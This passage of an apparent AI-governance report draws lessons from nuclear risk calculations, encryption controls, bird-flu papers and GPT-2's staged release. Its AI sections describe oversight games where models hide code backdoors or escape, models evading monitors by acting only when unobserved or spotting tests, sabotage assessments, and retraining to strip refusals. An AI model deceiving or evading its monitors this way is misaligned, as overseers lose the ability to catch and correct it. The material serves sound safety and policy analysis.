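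Bethe had sounded less certain thirty years earlier. In the same journal, Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken", and Time quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was sick of the subject and playing down how much it had worried people in 1945. Bethe thought Compton had never seen the later calculations, which may be why Compton was still talking about odds in 1959.

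The number has changed as people copied it. Horgan gives it as one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), which calls the story apocryphal, gives it as three in a hundred thousand, ninety times as high. Mistakes like these are easy to make and hard to notice when a number has no published calculation behind it.

If Buck reported him correctly, though, Compton set a limit on acceptable risk before he knew the answer, and AI developers could do the same. His limit was not especially strict. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing everyone is equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations, and nobody had asked those people whether they accepted the risk.

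### Castle Bravo

Eight years after LA-602, physicists from the same laboratory seriously underestimated the power of a hydrogen bomb. They expected the Castle Bravo test, held in the Marshall Islands in March 1954, to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, but it released about 15 million. The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers had counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They had assumed that lithium-7 would do almost nothing, but it produced tritium too. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

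Castle Bravo's yield was two and a half times the prediction. An equally large underestimate of the heat gained by burning air would have exceeded the safety margin of 1.6 in LA-602. But Bravo's designers were estimating the most likely yield, and such an estimate doesn't allow for a reaction that everyone has overlooked. Konopinski and his colleagues calculated an upper limit on the heat instead. They counted every collision as a reaction, so their limit allowed for ways of fusing nitrogen that they hadn't thought of.

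If a developer reports that a model broke its instructions in 1% of tests, that figure is a best estimate, and the true rate could be much higher if the testers overlooked something. To set an upper limit, the developer would have to rely on a restriction the model can't get around, such as which actions the surrounding software allows.

### Event trees and fault trees

Nuclear engineers knew that a reactor core could melt, but they had little experience from which to estimate how often. By 1975, American commercial reactors had run for some 200 reactor-years without a core melting. By a standard statistical rule, that record makes a rate above roughly one in 70 per reactor-year unlikely, but it is consistent with both one in 100 and one in a million. American regulators later wanted core damage to be rarer than one in 10,000 per reactor-year.

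The US Atomic Energy Commission therefore asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to work out the risk from the failures of pumps, valves and other parts. His team of 60 people took three years and spent about $4 million. The commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400. It was the first full-scale use of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident by combining the chances of the failures that lead to it.

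An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches wherever a safety system may work or fail. In an example with invented numbers, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Emergency cooling then fails one time in 100. If it does, the core melts, and the containment building fails to hold the radioactivity one time in 10.

| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
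| Emergency cooling works | 0.001 × 0.99 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Cooling fails, containment holds | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 9 in a million |
| Cooling fails, containment fails | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in a million |

A fault tree works backwards from one failure to its causes, and can supply the probabilities for the branches. Suppose emergency cooling fails if a valve sticks, which has a chance of 0.0075, or if both pumps break down. Each pump has a 0.05 chance of breaking down, so the chance that both do is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. Adding the chances of the two causes gives 0.01, the one in 100 used above.

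The multiplication is only right if the failures are independent. Suppose that when the pipe breaks, there is a 1 in 500 chance of an electrical fault that disables both the emergency cooling and the containment. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It adds two in a million to the chance of a release, bringing the total to three in a million. An engineer who only multiplied the separate chances would miss two thirds of the risk.

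### What the Rasmussen study got right and wrong

Rasmussen's team concluded that reactors were very safe. It estimated that with 100 reactors running, a person's chance of dying in a reactor accident in any one year was 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for motor accidents and 1 in 2 million for lightning. Other accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to kill large numbers of people. These comparisons counted only deaths soon after an accident, not those from later cancers. The team thought its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

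Many critics disagreed, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed seven experts with a wide range of views on nuclear power to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure the team had greatly understated its uncertainty. Harold Lewis, the group's chairman, said on television in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the group had commended the team "for a good try".

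The study could have made reactors look safer than they were, because Rasmussen's team had too little data on many parts and no good way to quantify common-cause failures. Lewis and colleagues were also not convinced that fires and earthquakes mattered as little as the study claimed. But the study could also have made reactors look more dangerous than they were, because it gave operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. No tree can include every accident, so Lewis and colleagues wanted analysts to show, with reasonable assurance, that the accidents they had left out added little to the risk.

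Lewis and colleagues were harsher about how the study was presented and how the team handled criticism. The calculations were so hard to follow that outside experts struggled to check them, and the team had ignored or evaded some good criticisms. Politicians and the public mostly read the executive summary, which didn't stress the uncertainties enough. Some people used it to argue that the risks were acceptable, although the team had made no judgement about that.

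The nuclear industry's defenders thought the study's probabilities were too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimated that the study overstated the average risk by a factor of 12, but also that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. The second result is more striking because the industry had an interest in the first. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper comparing the study's predictions with the operating record, reports a milder industry view that the team had perhaps understated the uncertainty, but not necessarily by much.

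In 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its own study. Yet Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks, human error and disturbances that force a reactor to shut down as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that regulators paid them too little attention. Six months after their review, these problems led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the accident restored the study's reputation. The team's ranking of dangers proved more useful than its headline probabilities.

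### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

All these calculations could contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters when the calculated risk is tiny. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. If the catastrophe happens, the argument was either sound or unsound, so the chance of X is the sum of the chances of these two cases:

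P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) means the chance of X if the argument is sound, and this is the only part that a safety report calculates. Suppose it is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is flawed, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001

which comes to just over one in a million. The risk is about a thousand times the one in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

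A one in a thousand chance that a safety argument is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would need retracting if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1–2% of the time. Ord and colleagues recommend looking for likely mistakes in a safety argument by checking the theory, the model built from it and the arithmetic separately. The designers of Castle Bravo understood the theory but left a reaction out of the model. Lord Kelvin's mistake was in the theory. In the nineteenth century he wrongly calculated that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because the physics of his time didn't include radioactivity, which heats the earth from inside.

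The formula can be applied to particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, near New York, might create a strange form of matter that would convert the whole planet into the same matter. An influential safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the risk from black holes at a later collider below one in 10⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

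Physicists had argued that the first collider was safe because the earth had long survived natural high-energy collisions. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in this argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see a record of survival even if such collisions were dangerous. After allowing for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than earlier estimates.

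Their result points to the weakest part of the formula, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion, as Kempe's did when he tried to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Ord and colleagues accept that this chance is the hardest part to estimate, and changing it from one in a thousand to one in a hundred makes the final answer ten times larger. The formula is therefore a good reason to distrust a tiny estimate, but a poor way to calculate a better one.

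A second safety argument adds confidence if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Physicists defending the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva argued that any black hole it made would evaporate. They also argued that, even if it didn't, natural collisions would already have made similar black holes, and any dangerous ones would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Two tests of an AI model are much less independent if the model can recognise both as tests.

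For AI, the correction matters most when a developer claims that a risk is very low. Suppose a developer calculates a risk of 1 in 10,000, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed and a 2% chance of disaster if it is. The total risk is then about 11 in 10,000. The formula is less useful to someone who already puts the risk at 10%, because a mistake in their reasoning could just as easily have made the estimate too high.

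### The Compton constant

Engels, Tegmark and colleagues propose the name "Compton constant" for the probability that people lose control of an AI system far more capable than themselves. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Tegmark had called on companies to calculate this risk before releasing such a system, as physicists did before the first nuclear test. He put the chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90%.

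Engels and colleagues took a first step towards measuring the probability by having language models play games against each other. One model tried to do something it shouldn't, such as hide a flaw in a computer program, and another tried to catch it. The researchers then worked out how the chance of catching it changes as the models become more capable. They also considered supervision in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so three independent stages that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed only 51% of the time.

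They estimated how often such supervision would succeed against a model 400 points stronger on a chess-style rating scale. In a direct contest, a player with that lead should win ten times out of eleven.

| Game | What the supervisor has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret enemy among the players | 13.5% |
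| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story | 9.4% |

The best result is hardly better than tossing a coin, which would be right half the time. The failure rates in the other three games are close to Tegmark's 90%, but they can't support it as a forecast because the researchers told the models to be deceptive, and another language model decided what happened in the escape story. Engels and colleagues describe the games as simplified and want others to repeat the work in realistic settings.

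They also point out that the danger may recur. If p is the chance of losing control each time a company builds a new generation of AI, and a new generation arrives every τ years, the time until the chance of still having control falls to one half is

τ × log(½) / log(1 − p)

With a new generation every year, this is about 6.6 years if p is 10% and 69 years if p is 1%. The calculation assumes that p stays the same. But "constant" is a misleading name, because p depends on the system, its safeguards and the people running it, and a company could change all of them.

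### Risk assessment without a tested theory

Experts disagree widely about the probability of losing control of AI. Engels and colleagues report that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put it at 10–20%, that the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it negligible, and that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, considers loss of control the default outcome. These are informed opinions, as were the biologists' estimates of danger at Asilomar. Averaging them would hide how much the experts disagree and wouldn't explain why.

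Developers have tended to describe the risk in words. In early 2026 Anthropic published a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work in ways that led to catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible, without giving a probability. This is more honest than inventing a number, but one reader can take "very low" to mean one in a hundred while another takes it to mean one in a million.

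Other researchers want developers to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Korbak and colleagues describe how a developer might argue that monitoring and restrictions would contain a model even if it tried to cause harm. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), nobody has yet demonstrated a safety case of this kind.

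An event tree for such a case might have branches for whether the model attempts something harmful, whether a monitor misses it, and whether staff fail to stop it in time. Testers can measure some of these, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it counted how often GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in simulation. But the branches aren't independent. A valve can't choose to stick when the pumps are broken, whereas a model that wanted to avoid detection might act only when it expected the monitor to fail. A monitor that catches 99% of attempts in tests could then catch far fewer in use.

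The comparison with the physicists is weakest here. Konopinski and his colleagues could set an upper limit on the rate of an unmeasured reaction because they had a tested theory of how nuclei collide and how hot electrons lose energy. Rasmussen's team had no such limit, but it had failure records for many reactor parts. AI researchers have no theory that rules out a dangerous ability in a trained model, and their records go out of date with each new model.

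*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the difference is one of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and people who have to make a choice must use whatever rough estimates they can get. This is a good argument for acting on rough estimates. NASA's managers should have listened to the engineers, and a government can reasonably act on a disputed 10% risk of disaster. But acting on an estimate doesn't make it more precise, and calling it a calculation like the one in LA-602 implies a precision that nobody has.

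### Whether to give a number

A developer who gives no probability avoids false precision but makes it impossible to compare the risk with a limit. A single figure allows the comparison and is easy to remember, but its qualifications tend to get dropped, as happened with Rasmussen's figures in the executive summary and Compton's in magazines. A wide range with the reasoning attached is harder to quote but usually better, provided outsiders can follow each step and change the assumptions.

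Lewis and colleagues recommended using trees to find out how accidents might happen, even where the data were too poor to give reliable probabilities. This is probably the best use of trees for AI at present. A developer can rank the ways its safeguards might fail, look for any single cause that would defeat several safeguards, and work on those problems first.

Whoever commissions the assessment should set the acceptable risk beforehand and let people outside the company challenge it. An assessment is suspect if the limit moves after the result comes in, if the summary sounds more confident than the analysis, or if the stated range is so narrow that a single forgotten cause would put the true risk outside it. It has failed if it identifies the most likely accidents and nobody changes their priorities, as happened with small leaks in the 1970s.

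## Deciding what to publish and what to keep secret

Outsiders can check a developer's safety claims only if they can see the evidence, but some of that evidence would also help people cause harm. A researcher who finds a prompt that makes chatbots explain how to grow a dangerous virus has to decide whom to tell. A researcher who finds a cheaper way to train models faces the same decision, since careless developers could use it as easily as careful ones. AI safety researchers usually compare this decision with the one physicists faced over uranium in 1939 and 1940. The later disputes over encryption and bird flu are less famous but in some ways more similar to the situation in AI.

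### Szilard's secret patent

Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, soon after fleeing from Germany to England. If a neutron could make an atom release two more neutrons, those could set off two more atoms, then four, and so on. He applied for a patent in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep it secret, warning that the idea might lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses the physicists' letters, cables and later interviews to reconstruct what followed. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists working in the dangerous area should show their results only to colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, suspected him of wanting to make money from the patent, and disliked scientific secrecy on principle.

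In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian Alex Wellerstein defends these physicists, who can seem short-sighted. Nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus, and Szilard knew of no substance that would react as he hoped. He wanted to begin his search with iridium, which is fifteen places away from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein thinks people could reasonably have taken Szilard for a crank at the time, and that he looks like a visionary only if one leaves out his mistakes.

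The patent's purpose is uncertain. Weart describes it as an attempt to control how people used the idea, while Wellerstein thinks Szilard wanted to interest British officials who might pay for research. Grace left the question open in her report. According to MIRI, she concluded that the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

### The campaign of 1939

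News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard, who had moved there, suggested to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University that physicists should keep their work on it secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and that the cautious course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris about the danger of a bomb, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own work on fission and asking him to help a refugee scientist, but said nothing about secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and the French assumed Szilard had given up.

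By mid-March the groups in Paris and New York had each found that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had already sent their papers to the *Physical Review* when Szilard and Edward Teller argued for holding them back. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to wait. Then they learnt that Joliot-Curie's team had published in *Nature*. Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the average number of neutrons per fission, which would show whether a chain reaction could sustain itself.

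Szilard and his friends now cabled Paris with a more practical scheme. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to prove who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, and that anyone could keep important results from military experts. According to Ord, Bohr also objected on principle, because he wanted science to rise above national disputes. He still drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait before publishing.

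Joliot-Curie refused in early April. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he doubted that every laboratory would keep to an agreement promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees. If others published first, his team might lose the credit and therefore money for research on nuclear power. He expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. An inaccurate news release made matters worse by suggesting that the Washington group had already announced the main result. On 22 April, *Nature* published his team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

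Weart suggests that the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Anyone who wants a similar agreement about AI should probably settle it with the leading groups before one of them has a result to publish. But even a well-organised agreement might have gained only a little time. Ord reports that once they knew about fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week.

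### How American physicists censored themselves

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans kept publishing. Szilard and Albert Einstein had just written to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb. The committee Roosevelt set up did almost nothing about secrecy. At one of its meetings in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

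Szilard had already held back a paper of his own, which concluded that a nuclear reactor would probably work. He then asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that it could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually asked him to keep the figure secret. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper on how a reactor could produce a new element, later named plutonium. Turner agreed to delay it, although he hadn't realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb. Two physicists at Berkeley hadn't seen the connection to a bomb either, and in June they published the first step of the same process.

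Their paper brought protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had meanwhile begun asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee, which circulated them by post and decided which to withhold. He expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement. As German troops overran France, Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

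Weart thinks keeping the carbon measurement secret might have changed the course of the war. German physicists measured carbon wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But Ord points out that Soviet physicists published an accurate figure for carbon in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans don't seem to have noticed. MIRI reports that Grace thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project. She adds that this may have made little difference, because the project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

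Wellerstein gives Szilard less credit than most popular accounts do for starting the Manhattan Project. He thinks the turning point was a British report in 1941, which persuaded American science administrators that a bomb was practical. He thinks Szilard's campaign for secrecy mattered more than the letter to Roosevelt, because it got physicists into the habit of reviewing papers for security. Control passed gradually from the physicists to civilian officials and then to the army. He told Grace that the people who built this system expected it to be temporary, but the secrecy about the bomb became permanent.

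### Leaks and spies

Some 130,000 people helped to build the atomic bomb, yet the wartime head of censorship called it the "best-kept single secret of the war". History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* quotes him and contrasts his claim with Wellerstein's finding that the project was something of an open secret in Washington. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, a reporter for the Cleveland newspaper came across Los Alamos and wrote about it a year and a half before Hiroshima. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* reports that security agents investigated more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, most of them apparently by accident. Wellerstein's *Death dust, 1941* (2014) notes that the general idea of atomic bombs was a staple of science journalism and science fiction by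 the early 1940s.

The leaks that mattered most went undetected. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a page of the Manhattan Project's own history, written in 1944, when the project believed it had kept spies from getting any substantial amount of information. In fact the Soviet Union obtained perhaps 10,000 typed pages. A summary of the British report of July 1941 reached Moscow that September, around the time American scientists saw the report. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

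Ord uses this record to warn against leaving AI safety work until last. He infers that even an AI project as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He considers the objection that no other country spied as well as the Soviet Union, whose agents could recruit people who believed in communism. He replies that a belief in open technology might also motivate people to leak AI secrets.

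But a rival that steals an idea doesn't catch up at once. The Soviet Union still needed uranium, reactors and factories, and it tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans. Historians' estimates usually say its spies saved it one to two years. A rival that learnt a new training method would likewise need chips and staff to use it. Ord's advice to do safety research alongside other AI research is still sound, because a developer can't know how long its lead will last.

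Secrecy can also reveal information. Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals. The US government released an official account, the Smyth Report, in August 1945 and cut a sentence about a reactor problem from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learnt that the problem was important. Outsiders could also work out missing details themselves. *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how William Stephens and eight colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out that autumn to deduce how the bomb worked and publish the details, which displeased the War Department.

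The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most useful secret about the atomic bomb, which was that one could be built. Once rivals know that an approach works, they know where to spend their money. Something similar happened with AI in 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning and didn't explain how it had trained the model, but about four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, along with its weights and an account of the method.

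### How secrecy affected decisions

After the war, secrecy damaged the American government's planning. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, won arguments by pointing out that his opponents hadn't seen the secret information. Groves expected the American monopoly on the bomb to last a long time. Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Szilard disagreed, but security rules kept them from making their case properly, and President Truman accepted Groves's view. Groves also discredited critics, including Szilard, by calling them careless with secrets. Szilard had petitioned in 1945 against using the bomb on Japan without warning.

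Even military planners lacked basic facts. A January 1946 war plan called for 196 atomic bombs, including reserves, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year. The Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that Groves was withholding intelligence from them. In February 1946, news of Soviet spies frightened the public and reduced support for international control of atomic energy.

Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that secrecy sometimes helps cooperation, for example when leaders make peace offers that their voters would punish them for. But they warn that it gives great power to whoever controls the information. An AI developer that keeps its safety test results secret could use that power to dismiss regulators' worries as uninformed. This is a reason to let some outsiders see everything, even when the public can't.

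### The attempt to control encryption

From 1954 the US government classed encryption as a munition, so exporting it without permission was a crime. This caused little trouble while only soldiers, diplomats and spies needed codes. Then in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published *New Directions in Cryptography*. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand. Diffie and Hellman proposed giving each person a public key, which anyone could use to encode a message, and a private key for decoding it. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology soon found a practical way to do this, known as RSA after their initials.

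In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wrote to a professional society of engineers warning that presenting cryptography research to foreigners might break the export rules. The agency said that he had acted on his own. It later obtained a secrecy order on one academic's invention, but withdrew it after protests. In the early 1980s it arranged for researchers to send it papers voluntarily before publication, much as physicists had sent theirs to Breit. But the NSA was asking people to withhold work in peacetime, and the central ideas were already public.

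Britain's codebreaking agency, GCHQ, had been more successful at keeping its work secret. Its mathematicians worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption between 1970 and 1974, and the agency didn't reveal this until 1997. But the secrecy achieved little, because academics rediscovered the ideas within a few years.

The export rules lasted longer. By the 1990s American companies could generally export encryption software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In 1995 a French student broke a message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days by trying possible keys on computers at his institute and elsewhere. Companies complained that customers would buy stronger products abroad. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP had already spread over the internet, and its supporters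 printed the source code in a book because the rules didn't cover books.

In 1993 the Clinton administration tried a compromise called the Clipper chip. It would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold part of every key, and police with legal authority could use the keys to listen in. Civil liberties groups and technology companies opposed it. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the police access by trial and error. A 16-bit code protected it, so about 65,000 attempts would usually be enough. The government had dropped the chip by 1996.

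When Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, officials told him he would need an arms dealer's licence. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. People sometimes overstate this ruling by citing it as proof that the government can't restrict the publication of code. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 1999 but then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government removed most of the restrictions in 2000, before the rehearing. Another appeals court ruled that year that the First Amendment covers code. But governments can still regulate protected speech for strong enough reasons, and no court has settled how this would apply to a model's weights.

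The controls failed mainly because strong encryption needed only published mathematics and an ordinary computer, and because banks, companies and private citizens all wanted it. They did delay its use in everyday products for some years. They also left many websites with a security flaw. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick these sites into using the old export-grade keys, which their software still accepted.

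### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets because the disease affects them much as it does people. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

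The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals in December to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Officials hoped to give the full papers to scientists and health workers who needed them, but they couldn't find a workable way to decide who qualified, and they worried that export and freedom of information laws might interfere with the plan. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference.

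In March 2012, while flu researchers had voluntarily paused such experiments, the board reversed its advice after reviewing revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. The new versions made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air did not die of the virus, and board members heard that knowing the mutations could help health workers spot dangerous strains. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the meeting had favoured supporters of publication. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

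The board probably had good reasons to change its mind about these two papers. But it received them after the experiments were over, when destroying the results was unthinkable and sharing them selectively was impractical. That same March, the US government announced a policy requiring agencies to look for such risks in the research they funded. AI developers can likewise decide, before they run an experiment, who may see a dangerous result.

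### Whether AI has what secrecy needs

Secrecy worked best when few groups could make a discovery, when people could recognise what to hide, and when rivals also needed something physical that was hard to get.

| Condition | Fission, 1940 | Encryption, 1976–2000 | H5N1, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few groups | A few laboratories and journals in each country | Universities, companies and hobbyists worldwide | Two teams, though others had the skills |
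| Recognisable secrets | Some, such as the figure for carbon | Yes, but researchers had published them | A short list of mutations |
| Physical bottleneck | Uranium, reactors and factories | None | Virus samples and specialised laboratories |
| Result | Censorship held in America, but not against Soviet spies | Controls collapsed | Journals published in full |

A result is harder to keep secret when more groups could publish it, because one group publishing can be enough to reveal it. If each of five groups has an independent 95% chance of staying silent, the chance that they all do is 77%. With fifty groups it is 8%. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) adds that even well-meaning groups have this problem, because whoever judges the danger to be smallest will publish. Joliot-Curie, for example, published because he thought a bomb was many years away.

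Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and they already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for instance, didn't disclose the model's size or training data. These companies can therefore keep the details of frontier training secret, although staff who move between them take what they know with them. Secrecy is much less likely to work for ideas that academics could find with a modest budget. Thousands of researchers post their papers online without going through an editor, so nobody can do what Breit did.

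The danger of an AI result is often harder to recognise than the importance of the figure for carbon, and even the physicists missed the significance of the Berkeley paper. A working cyberattack is plainly dangerous, but methods that make models more reliable or easier to understand are harder to judge because they may both improve safety and speed up the development of more powerful systems. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published a way of training AI from human judgements about its behaviour. OpenAI later used this approach to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off a commercial race.

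Chips are a physical bottleneck for training a frontier model, but they are much less of a bottleneck once people can copy its weights, as the comparison with uranium showed. People can also cheaply retrain a published model to remove its refusals. The physicists who withheld papers could still publish them later, but nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded.

### From GPT-2 to restricted access

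In 2019 OpenAI tried a gradual release with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text. The company feared that people would use it for spam and fake news, so in February it released only a small version. Larger versions followed in May and August. Also in August, two graduate students announced their own copy of the full model, which they said cost about $50,000 of computing to train. OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

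Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger for publicity. GPT-2 did turn out to be fairly harmless, but nobody knew that when OpenAI decided to wait, so the outcome is little evidence of whether the decision was reasonable. The delay gave researchers some months to study the smaller versions. It couldn't have lasted much longer, because the model was cheap to copy.

Most leading developers now keep their models' weights private and sell access, so they can watch for misuse and withdraw a customer's access. They can also give some users more abilities than others, for example by letting a small group of vetted testers use a model's full hacking abilities while the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. This is close to what officials wanted for the bird flu papers, but it is easier to manage because the company can check each user's identity and cut them off.

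Restricted access also has drawbacks. Defenders whom the company leaves out may face attackers with similar tools, and independent researchers can't study abilities they can't use. The restriction protects the public only until someone steals the weights or another developer publishes a comparable model.

### Handling a particular finding

Full publication is the best choice for most alignment research, because others can then check the work and secrecy would achieve little if several groups are close to the same result. Researchers should be more careful with a finding that directly helps attackers and is of little use to anyone else. Publication has gone wrong if people use the details to cause harm before anyone can defend against it.

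Delaying publication makes sense when someone can fix the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public. The deadline prevents the maker from ignoring the flaw, and the researcher still gets the credit. An AI company can often block one harmful prompt in that time, but not fix the general weakness behind it. When the weakness can't be fixed in time, a researcher can describe it publicly and leave out the working examples. A delay isn't working if the maker keeps asking for extensions without producing a fix.

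Sharing a result with a chosen group requires somebody to choose the members, keep the material safe and settle disputes. Government institutes that test AI could do this. If they made the arrangements in advance, they would be better placed than the flu board was. The group needs some members who don't benefit from the project, and it has to be small enough that somebody can keep track of who has a copy.

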